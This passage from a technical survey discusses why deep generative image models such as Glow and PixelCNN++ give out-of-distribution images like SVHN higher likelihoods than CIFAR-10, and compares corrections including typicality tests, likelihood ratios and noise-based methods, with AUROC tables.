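The strongest inversions disappear, but the gains are much smaller where likelihoods overlap. Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction reached 0.835 on SVHN when applied to the same CIFAR-10 flow.

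The two-threshold figures are more favourable than ordinary AUROCs. Varying a single threshold gives one curve of detection rates against false alarms, but varying two gives a region of possible results, and Kamkari and colleagues measure the area under its upper edge. Each point on that edge uses the pair of thresholds that works best against the OOD set being tested, whereas a real detector would have to choose its pair without seeing that set. The result can also never be worse than likelihood alone, because the LID threshold can be set so low that it has no effect. The equal scores in the last row are therefore no evidence that the method does no harm where likelihood already works.

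Likelihood and LID are also closely related in a flow. The volume term in the likelihood is the negative sum of the logarithms of the same singular values that the LID estimate counts. Small singular values raise the likelihood and lower the LID, so the calculation itself creates some tendency for high likelihood to go with low LID. As in DoSE, the benefit comes from looking at the parts of the likelihood separately.

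The method needs the complete Jacobian for every test image. Computing it is feasible for flows with coupling layers, but Bomatter and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding to be practical for modern flow-matching models.

Measuring how steeply the log-likelihood changes around an image takes less computation and can also reveal narrow peaks. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes this gradient as a measure of typicality and reports that it does better than other scores on various benchmarks. Kamkari and colleagues found it inconsistent. With their flows, the size of the gradient had an AUROC of 0.722 on SVHN for the CIFAR-10 model but 0.200 on CIFAR-10 for the SVHN model. The method also has a weakness with the Gaussian, whose gradient is zero at the centre. A rule that rejects steep slopes would therefore accept the centre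 as the most familiar point.

### The likelihood of a model's own samples

Kamkari and colleagues also scored images that the models had generated, and these usually had lower likelihoods than both the real test images and the OOD images. When they replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with images generated by the CIFAR-10 flow, the AUROC of likelihood on SVHN fell from 0.063 to 0.014. The drop was larger for a flow trained on MNIST, whose likelihoods separated real digits from pictures of clothing perfectly (AUROC 1.000). With generated digits, the AUROC was 0.007, because nearly every picture of clothing had a higher likelihood than the generated digits.

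A perfectly fitted model would give its own samples and new genuine images the same range of likelihoods, so a difference between the two ranges is a sign of imperfect fit. Because of this difference, genuine images lie outside the imperfect model's typical set in the strict sense, which helps explain why the typicality test worked better when it estimated entropy from training images.

Generated images are a clean test of the geometric explanation because they come from the model's own distribution. The flow assigns house numbers a higher density than these images but does not generate them, so house numbers must lie in a region with high density and low probability. The two-threshold method separated generated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.950. Kamkari and colleagues take such results as evidence against Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who attribute the inversion to errors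 in the fitted model.

Kamkari and colleagues suggest that generated images get low likelihoods because of how a flow handles fine detail. Neighbouring pixels in real images are easy to predict, so the latent values for fine detail in those images lie very close to zero. To generate an image, the flow draws these values from the full Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1, so it usually starts from less dense points. This explanation applies only to flows, but diffusion models also gave their own samples low likelihoods, and the paper leaves the reason open.

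## Whether a perfect density model would also fail

All the image models described so far fit their training data imperfectly, so a better model might not rate house numbers above photographs. Duarte and colleagues state in their review that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection, but researchers disagree. Some argue that density is the wrong quantity to threshold, so even the true density of the photographs could rank images wrongly. Others argue that the true density would separate the photographs from the house numbers and that the models are at fault.

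### Changing how an image is recorded

A camera could store brightness or the square root of brightness, and converting between them loses no information. Whether an image is out-of-distribution shouldn't depend on that choice. Le Lan and Dinh propose a more general principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should give the same results after any continuous, invertible change of representation.

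Density violates this principle. If z = f(x), the change-of-variables formula gives

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

so density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

For example, suppose a quantity x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, so large values are more common than small ones. Squaring x gives a number with density 1 everywhere. Raising x to the fourth power stretches lengths by a factor of 4x³, so the density becomes 2x / 4x³, or 1 / (2x²).

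| Quantity recorded | Density at the point x = 0.1 | Density at the point x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

All three rows describe the same data, and every density is exact. Under Bishop's rule, 0.1 is the less familiar point if one records x, and 0.9 is if one records x⁴. If one records x², every point has exactly the average log-density, so neither Bishop's rule nor the typicality test can distinguish the two points.

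The same thing can happen in any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the density is positive everywhere, remapping a single coordinate can rank the points by density in almost any order. In two or more dimensions, a remapping can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. A flow that turned its training data into a perfect standard Gaussian could therefore still place outliers near the centre.

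These remappings are artificial, but ordinary image processing can also have a large effect. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a file stores their square roots, which is similar to the gamma correction in many image formats. The log-density then changes by 1 + ½ log₂ x bits for each pixel value x. An image with values around 0.8 gains 0.84 bits per dimension, while one with values around 0.05 loses 1.16. The 2-bit difference is larger than the 1.075 bits per dimension separating SVHN from CIFAR-10 under Glow. Square-root encoding probably wouldn't stop SVHN from getting the higher likelihood, though, because the two datasets have similar average brightness.

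In another example, Le Lan and Dinh leave the pixel values as they are and generate 15,625 coloured pixels from a known density. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) A viewer would probably pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the black shades cover a thousand times as much volume in colour space as the white ones, so the two groups have equal density, and only the dark grey has a lower density. That lower density is correct, since the grey pixels are the rarest group, but it doesn't match what a viewer would notice.

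The remapping argument applies to densities. PixelCNN also shows the inversion, but it assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and relabelling the 256 values of a pixel leaves the probability of an image unchanged. The argument therefore doesn't directly cover PixelCNN. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this limit but point out that how discrete data is divided into categories is also an arbitrary choice.

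### If photographs and house numbers never overlap

No remapping can raise a density of zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, base their reply on this fact. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it could ever produce. They argue that one wouldn't expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples. If the supports don't overlap, a perfect model gives every house number a density of zero, and likelihood has an AUROC of exactly 1. The inversion must then come from estimation error. (Kim and Yoon cite this paper as showing that a perfect model can also produce the inversion, which is the opposite of its conclusion.)

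The two sides therefore assume different things about the data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the supports are disjoint and admit that nobody can test this. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the true density is positive everywhere, and point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs would make this true.

Noise does make the supports overlap, but it need not change the ranking. Suppose the photographs carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a house number differs from the nearest possible photograph by a typical 0.1 per pixel value. The log-density of the house number is then at least

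3,072 × 0.1² / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 154,000 nats

below the peak density of the noise. An average noisy photograph is less than 9,000 nats below it. About 1,500 of these come from the noise, and at most 7,400 from the rarity of the particular photograph, since the Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues can encode an average one in 10,640 bits. A perfect model would still rank the house number far below the photographs. To reverse this, a remapping would have to stretch space around the photographs about e⁴⁷ times as much in every dimension.

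The reply therefore requires only that the distribution of photographs has almost no density near house numbers, not that the density there is exactly zero. This is plausible for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but less plausible when the training distribution could occasionally produce the unfamiliar inputs.

Zhang and colleagues agree that density can fail in such cases even with a perfect model. They add that no detector can be perfect in these cases, and that a worse density model can be a better detector. To demonstrate this, they treated a published Glow as the true distribution, generated 40,000 images from it and trained a smaller Glow on them. On new images from the published Glow, the smaller one was the worse density model, averaging 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45. But it was slightly better at detecting CelebA faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

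They also prove that no score can detect every OOD distribution. For example, moving each sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian onto a diagonal line, without changing its distance from the centre, produces a very different distribution but leaves each sample's density under the original Gaussian unchanged. Neither likelihood nor typicality can then distinguish the moved samples from the originals better than chance. Any claim that a detector works must therefore specify the kind of OOD input.

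### How small an error is enough

If the inversion is an error, it must have little effect on generated images or test likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million genuine images, all equally probable, and 10,000 OOD images. If a model wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to the OOD images, each OOD image has a probability of 10⁻⁶, while each genuine image has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every OOD image then ranks above every genuine one, although the average negative log-likelihood of genuine images has risen only from 13.816 to 13.826 nats.

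With only 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough, and it would raise the loss by 0.0001 nats. The fewer images an OOD set contains, the smaller the error needed. This could explain why simple images get higher likelihoods, since there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

This explanation is compatible with the geometric account that Kamkari and colleagues presented as evidence against it. In their account, the model assigns house-number images a tiny total probability, which is still an error if the true probability is zero.

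With limited data, maximum likelihood training favours densities that are too widely spread, because the KL divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero density to images that can occur.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the PixelCNN++ architecture prevents the model from giving OOD data lower likelihood. They trained it to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST while lowering that of MNIST, much as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with RealNVP. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of FashionMNIST fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, a drop of about 0.02 bits per dimension. The architecture can therefore represent a density that fits FashionMNIST well and gives MNIST low likelihood. But the training used MNIST images, so the experiment doesn't show how to find such a density when the OOD inputs are unknown.

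Zhang and colleagues also criticise the choice of the typical set, because other sets are also small and contain nearly all the probability. For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a sequence of 100 heads isn't typical, but it is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times as probable as any one sequence of 100 flips with 75 heads. Replacing one of those 75-head sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. Size and probability alone therefore can't justify calling the all-heads sequence out-of-distribution. Only the typical set has members that are all about equally probable, and they see no reason why OOD detection should require that.

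The swap shows that the usual argument for a typicality test is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the test makes many mistakes, because it affects only two sequences among more than 10²³. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the test works because it corrects for estimation error. If a model wrongly gives images of house numbers too much density, their likelihoods will be far from the average likelihood of the training images.

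### Splitting the likelihood into divergence and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show how even a perfect model can produce an inversion when supports overlap. Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q the OOD distribution with density q, and p the model's density. Adding and subtracting log q gives

mean over Q of log p = mean over Q of log q − mean over Q of log(q / p) = −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ p)

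where H is the entropy. The same formula holds for P, so the difference is

mean over P − mean over Q = [KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p)] + [H(Q) − H(P)]

Likelihood ranks the two sets correctly on average when this difference is positive. The first bracket compares how badly the model fits the two sets, which is useful for detection. The second doesn't depend on the model, and it can outweigh the first if the OOD data have much lower entropy than the training data.

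A pair of Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions confirms this. Let P be a standard Gaussian and let the model match it exactly, so that KL(P ‖ p) is zero. Let Q be a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. Then

KL(Q ‖ p) = 1,536 × (0.8² − 1 − log 0.8²) = 132.5 nats

H(Q) − H(P) = 3,072 × log 0.8 = −685.5 nats

The sum is −553 nats, so the OOD samples have a higher average log-density even though the model is perfect. With a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 0.8, the sum would be +676 nats and the ranking would be correct, so the inversion again occurs in only one direction.

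A difference in averages doesn't by itself determine how individual samples rank. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem address this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average. In the Gaussian example, the log-density of a random OOD sample exceeds that of a random in-distribution sample by 553 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 47. By the inequality, the OOD sample has the higher density in at least 99.3% of pairs, so the AUROC is below 0.01.

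This example shows that an inversion can occur without estimation error, but it doesn't show that the inversion on SVHN has the same cause. The decomposition holds for any model, however well it fits. If photographs and house numbers have disjoint supports, the KL divergence of the house numbers from a perfect model of the photographs is infinite, and no difference in entropy can outweigh it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

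The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389 bits per dimension for SVHN, which is the sum of SVHN's entropy and the KL divergence. Their Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy, so the entropy is between 0 and 2.057 bits per dimension. The divergence is therefore between 0.332 and 2.389 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 to 7,340 bits per image. Narrowing this range would require a better estimate of SVHN's entropy, which is hard to obtain in so many dimensions.

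The derivation also assumes that the distributions have densities over the whole space, so it doesn't apply directly to models that place all their probability on a lower-dimensional surface. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem mention flows of this kind, trained on FashionMNIST, that correctly gave MNIST lower likelihood. They conjecture that differences in entropy affect such models less.

### Why likelihood ratios help

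Subtracting the log-likelihood under a reference model r removes the entropy:

mean over Q of log(p / r) = KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ p)

This is true whether the reference is a compressor, a model of noisy copies or a model of general photographs. The remainder depends on how well each model fits the OOD data. For the ratio to work reliably, the reference should fit the OOD data at least about as well as it fits the training data.

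The two Gaussians show why this condition matters. The table gives the average log-likelihood ratio, in nats, for two references. A low ratio should mark OOD samples.

| Reference model | In-distribution samples | OOD samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.8 | 178.5 | −132.5 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 | 977.3 | 1,392.1 |

The narrow reference matches the OOD distribution and gives the correct order. The wide reference fits the OOD samples even worse than the in-distribution ones, so the inversion remains although the entropy cancels. This may also be why the PNG correction fails for models trained on faces.

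Likelihood ratios also satisfy the principle of Le Lan and Dinh, because a change of representation divides both densities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Using density alone is equivalent to using a ratio with a uniform background, but a change of representation changes which distribution is uniform. A ratio makes the choice of background explicit, though choosing one still requires a guess about how the OOD inputs are distributed.

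### Adding more noise to less familiar images

Instead of cancelling the entropy, Kim and Yoon raise it for OOD inputs. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the OOD data increases their entropy, and a result called the entropy power inequality gives a minimum for the increase. It follows that

mean over P − mean over noisy Q ≥ (D/2) log(exp(2H(Q)/D) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ p)

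In the narrow Gaussian example, the right-hand side reaches zero at σ = 0.6, so any stronger noise guarantees the correct order on average.

Faint noise also reversed the ranking of SVHN in the experiments described earlier, but there the researchers knew which images were OOD. A detector doesn't know this, so Kim and Yoon set the amount of noise by comparing each test image with the training images. They call the method Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). It works as follows:

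1. Run the training images through ResNet-152, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and store their features after clipping unusually large values.
2. Compute the test image's features in the same way, and find its highest cosine similarity λ to any training image.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the test image.
4. Score the noisy image by its likelihood under a flow trained on the in-distribution data.

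An image with a similarity of 0.95 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.75 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A second version, SPEM-noise, gives the flow only the noise, with a scaling factor of 0.1 instead of 0.4. The table shows the AUROC for all ten dataset pairs with a Residual Flow. The last column uses the similarity λ alone as the score, without a flow.

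| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
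| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM scores above 0.92 on every pair, including the three with an inversion. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is not among the pairs.

The noise-only version matches or beats SPEM on nearly every pair, although the flow never receives the image. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, not image content, mainly determines how flows rank images. A simpler explanation is that the noise-only score depends on the image only through λ. Lower similarity means stronger noise, which generally gets a lower likelihood, so the flow mostly reproduces the ranking by similarity. The noise-only version's AUROC is never higher than that of similarity alone, and at most 0.007 lower.

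### What the pretrained classifier contributes

Similarity alone equals or beats the full SPEM method on nine of the ten pairs, and on the tenth it trails by 0.0003. The pretrained classifier therefore provides nearly all the detection ability on these benchmarks. That classifier, ResNet-152, learned from more than a million labelled photographs, so it has information about objects that a flow trained only on CIFAR-10 lacks. Kim and Yoon say they don't claim to surpass similarity alone.

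Changing how the features are computed can also change the results considerably. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, SPEM had an AUROC of 0.964 with ResNet-50, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, leaving out the clipping lowered the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.847.

To test whether the flow adds anything, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated the two sets moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76, and used them to set the noise for a flow trained on SVHN. The AUROC rose to 0.816 on CIFAR-10, 0.819 on CIFAR-100 and 0.785 on CelebA, so the flow did contribute. But the same flow's plain likelihood already scored at least 0.995 on all three sets, so noise based on poor similarities made detection much worse.

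A test with altered MNIST digits supports the same conclusion. Across 15 kinds of alteration, SPEM's largest advantage over similarity alone was 0.009, for changes in brightness. On rescaled digits, SPEM was 0.020 worse than similarity alone.

Another experiment by Kim and Yoon suggests that entropy is not the only influence on likelihood. They gave pure Gaussian noise of increasing strength to Glow models trained on different datasets. Noise of a given strength has the same entropy whichever model scores it. The CelebA model began to detect the noise at about the same strength as the SVHN model, and at a lower strength than the CIFAR-10 model, although they consider CelebA about as complex as CIFAR-10. They suggest that the KL divergence explains the difference. Their theory doesn't control this term, because it depends on the unknown OOD distribution.

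### Density and the probability of being OOD

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mainly criticise detectors based on classifiers, but they also argue that density answers the wrong question. A detector should estimate the probability that an input is OOD. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(OOD | x) / P(in | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | in)] · [P(OOD) / P(in)]

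where "in" stands for in-distribution. A generative model estimates only p(x | in). Without some assumption about p(x | OOD), that density doesn't determine the odds.

Their example uses in-distribution data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is also a Gaussian with variance 1, but with a variable mean. With a mean of 0, it is a perfect density model, and its likelihood has an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the mean very far to the left makes it a terrible density model but raises the AUROC to 0.92, the highest any score can reach here, because the likelihood then falls from left to right. This works only because the OOD data lie to the right. If they had a mean of −2, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.08.

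Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in trained models. Among RealNVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA, those that fitted faces best were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet classifier, and detection steadily improved as they made the fit worse.

They don't regard typicality as a neutral replacement for density either, because whether a point is typical depends on which property one measures. The centre of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is very unusual if one measures distance from the centre, but ordinary if one measures the average of the coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly all samples. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at a typical distance from the centre, but its average is 55 standard deviations from zero.

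Density can also reflect distinctions that don't matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the breeds makes every dog look less familiar than any cat. For a user who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats, they recommend modelling only the broad categories. Choosing the right level of detail again requires knowing what should count as OOD.

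If the training distribution contained dogs and cats but no other animals, a perfect model would give an elephant a probability of zero, lower than that of even the rarest breed. But a real model gives an elephant some probability, which may be higher than that of a rare dog.

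## CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100: likelihoods that overlap

A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives much higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers than to its own training images. It gives CIFAR-100 images about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10 images, although the two datasets share no classes.

### Near chance, but not inverted

Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used likelihood to detect CIFAR-100 images, with AUROCs of 0.582 and 0.526 respectively. Both values are slightly above 0.5, so CIFAR-10 images received the higher likelihood slightly more often than chance. Treating high likelihood as the sign of out-of-distribution data would raise the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.917, but would lower it below 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

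PixelCNN++ gives CIFAR-10 test images and CIFAR-100 different average likelihoods, at 2.21 and 2.27 per dimension. If these figures are in natural-log units, the averages are about 184 nats per image apart, which corresponds to a density ratio of 2²⁶⁶. The difference is almost useless for detection because likelihoods vary so widely within each set. If the scores of both sets follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.526 means that their averages are only 0.09 standard deviations apart. Under the same assumption, the AUROC of 0.083 on SVHN corresponds to a gap of about two standard deviations, with SVHN having the higher average likelihood.

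The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on ImageNet assigned modestly higher likelihoods to both CIFAR sets than to ImageNet, but this does not show that the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap.

### New photographs score lower than training photographs

Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10 training images as their in-distribution data. Their scores for the CIFAR-10 test images show how much this choice matters. S is their complexity score, computed here with the FLIF compressor.

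| Images treated as OOD | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

Glow gives slightly lower likelihoods to new photographs than to its training images, whichever dataset the new photographs come from. Most of the 0.582 comes from this effect.

The bell-curve assumption gives a rough way to subtract it. An AUROC of 0.582 is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.207, and 0.564 is the probability that it falls below 0.161. The difference between these two cutoffs, 0.046, corresponds to an AUROC of 0.518. The same calculation reduces Glow's 0.736 with S to about 0.63, and both PixelCNN++ figures to about 0.52.

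Measurements on held-out images support these estimates for plain likelihood. Morningstar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.520 with Glow, and Schirrmeister and colleagues found 0.517 with both Glow and PixelCNN++. Schirrmeister and colleagues warn that their results aren't comparable with those of Serrà and colleagues, because the latter used training images.

Larger models may not help either. Serrà and colleagues report that the AUROC of S on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.641 to 0.685, then 0.736, as they enlarged Glow. But as with SVHN, the last value seems to have been computed with FLIF instead of PNG. With PNG, the largest Glow reached only 0.683.

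### Two selections from one collection

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of small web pictures that Schirrmeister and colleagues used for their general model. The images in both sets therefore went through the same collection and shrinking process, without the differences in resizing that can make two datasets easy to tell apart.

The two sets are also about equally complex. When Serrà and colleagues used PNG file size alone as the score, treating large files as OOD, the AUROC was 0.483 on CIFAR-100 and 0.077 on SVHN.

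When a model is trained on a third dataset, its likelihood gives similar AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Morningstar and colleagues found that the likelihood of a Glow trained on SVHN had an AUROC of 0.990 on CIFAR-10 and 0.989 on CIFAR-100. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the values were 0.404 and 0.427.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also contain related classes, such as trucks and automobiles in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks, buses and streetcars in CIFAR-100. *Fake It Till You Make It* (2022), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data, matches every CIFAR-10 class with its nearest class in CIFAR-100.

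However, similar classes are not the main cause of the overlap. The likelihood ratio that Wang and colleagues tested failed to detect even the CIFAR-100 classes that are unlike CIFAR-10's, with an AUROC of only 0.45.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem split the gap between two datasets' average log-likelihoods into a difference in how well the model fits each dataset and a difference in entropy. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, file sizes suggest that the difference in entropy is close to zero. The whole gap is only about 184 nats for PixelCNN++, so unless the two differences cancel, the difference in fit must also be small. This means that a model fitted to CIFAR-10 describes CIFAR-100 photographs almost as well as new CIFAR-10 photographs.

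This limits what a complexity correction can do, because the difference in entropy that it cancels is small here. The correction can still help by reducing the spread of the scores, since much of the variation in likelihood within each set comes from complexity. For example, a gap of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.7 gives an AUROC of 0.52. If subtracting complexity left the gap unchanged but reduced the standard deviation to 0.2, the AUROC would rise to 0.58. A smaller spread would also make the difference between training and test images larger relative to that spread, which fits the rise from 0.564 to 0.618 in the table above.

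### Training on CIFAR-100 instead

Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained models on CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10. Adding the AUROCs for the two directions shows how much the training set matters. If a score ranked all the images in the same order whichever set the model had trained on, every pair ranked correctly in one direction would be ranked wrongly in the other, and the two AUROCs would add up to exactly 1.

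| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | Trained on CIFAR-100, tested on CIFAR-10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.517 | 0.492 | 1.009 |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood | 0.517 | 0.491 | 1.008 |
| Glow minus PNG | 0.573 | 0.441 | 1.014 |
| PixelCNN++ minus PNG | 0.571 | 0.442 | 1.013 |
| Glow minus general Glow | 0.668 | 0.528 | 1.196 |
| PixelCNN++ minus general PixelCNN++ | 0.635 | 0.545 | 1.180 |

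For plain likelihood, the sum is almost exactly 1. Both models rank CIFAR-10 photographs slightly higher on average, and training on CIFAR-100 barely changes that, so the 0.492 does not indicate a weak inversion in the reverse direction.

The PNG correction loses nearly as much in the second column as it gains in the first. It mostly moves CIFAR-100 photographs down the ranking, whichever set the model was trained on. Subtracting the likelihood of a general model with the same architecture does better, with a sum of almost 1.2, so this score does contain information about the training set.

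The comparison with a general model has an advantage on this pair because both CIFAR sets come from the general model's training collection. The general model has learned from photographs like those the ratio must flag, and possibly from some of the same ones.

The ratio works better for models trained on CIFAR-10 than for those trained on CIFAR-100. This may be because CIFAR-100 is broader. Its hundred classes include many mammals and vehicles, so a model trained on it covers much of what CIFAR-10 shows, while CIFAR-10 has no classes for flowers or furniture. In their work on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues called CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, which is wrong about the labels but may be roughly right about the range of images.

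### What the corrections achieve

The next table shows results for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100. They come from separate experiments, so it is safest to compare the two columns within a row. The last three rows come from *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), whose own method reconstructs an image's features with a diffusion model and measures the error.

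| Method and model | Experiment | Likelihood alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy background model, Glow | Morningstar and colleagues | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Ensemble score (WAIC), Glow | Morningstar and colleagues | 0.520 | 0.532 |
| Typicality of single images, Glow | Morningstar and colleagues | 0.520 | 0.548 |
| Density of states, Glow | Morningstar and colleagues | 0.520 | 0.569 to 0.571 |
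| Likelihood and local dimension, flow | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.521 | 0.562 |
| PNG file size, Glow | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.517 | 0.573 |
| General-image model, Glow | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.517 | 0.668 |
| FLIF file size, Glow, against training images | Serrà and colleagues | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| FLIF file size, PixelCNN++, against training images | Serrà and colleagues | 0.526 | 0.535 |
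| Outlier exposure, PixelCNN++ | Hendrycks and colleagues | – | 0.685 |
| VAE | *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction* | – | 0.560 |
| Diffusion model of pixels | *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction* | – | 0.824 |
| Diffusion model of features | *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction* | – | 0.875 |

Several methods that raise the AUROC on SVHN above 0.9, such as the density of states, raise it by only a few hundredths between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two others, the general-image model and the FLIF correction with Glow, each raise it by about 0.15, although part of the FLIF gain comes from using training images.

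Morningstar and colleagues also tested upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, for which likelihood had an AUROC of 0.505, slightly below the 0.520 for CIFAR-100. Turning a photograph upside down makes it unusual but preserves its colours and fine texture, so the result suggests that the arrangement of objects has little effect on the total likelihood.

This experiment was a poor test of the score with a noisy background model, because Morningstar and colleagues used only one fixed noise rate, 0.15. Subtracting the background hardly changed the ranking, and the AUROCs with and without it agreed to within 0.001 on CIFAR-100, CelebA, SVHN and small ImageNet images. A tuned version might behave differently.

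The diffusion results are much higher, but they use reconstruction error, which isn't a likelihood, so they don't show that diffusion likelihoods separate the two sets. The same comparison lists Glow at 0.736, exactly the value that Serrà and colleagues obtained with the FLIF correction and training images. The figure was almost certainly copied from their results rather than measured with plain likelihood.

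Likelihood regret and the hierarchical VAE are missing from the table because their usual benchmarks leave this pair out. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods on ten pairs of datasets, none of which matched CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The closest case is a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, where likelihood is also only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.572. Likelihood regret scored 0.616 and the hierarchical VAE 0.671. Both methods did much better on SVHN's house numbers, scoring 0.855 and 0.891. CelebA's faces, however, differ from CIFAR-10 more obviously than CIFAR-100's images do.

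### Detectors with labels or outside training

Detectors based on classifiers do far better on this pair. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used the pair as their main example of near-OOD detection, in which the unfamiliar classes are similar in meaning to the familiar ones. The best AUROC at the time for detecting CIFAR-10 images with models trained on CIFAR-100 was about 0.85.

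They started from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had already learned from ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with thousands of categories. They trained it further to classify one CIFAR set and then tried two scores:

- *Top probability.* The score is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class.
- *Mahalanobis distance.* The method fits a Gaussian to each class's features, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre.

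The second score comes from a simple density model too, but one of features instead of pixels.

Newer results show how much of the performance depends on the earlier training. In *Attraction–Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested small residual networks trained only on the CIFAR images and labels. One of their scores, CTM, measures the angle between an image's features and the average features of the nearest class.

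| Detector | Earlier training | CIFAR-10 in, CIFAR-100 out | CIFAR-100 in, CIFAR-10 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, top probability (2026) | None | 0.872 | 0.785 |
| ResNet-18, CTM (2026) | None | 0.887 | 0.773 |
| Large residual network, Mahalanobis (2021) | ImageNet-21k | 0.946 | 0.901 |
| Vision transformer, top probability (2021) | ImageNet-21k | 0.978 | 0.921 |
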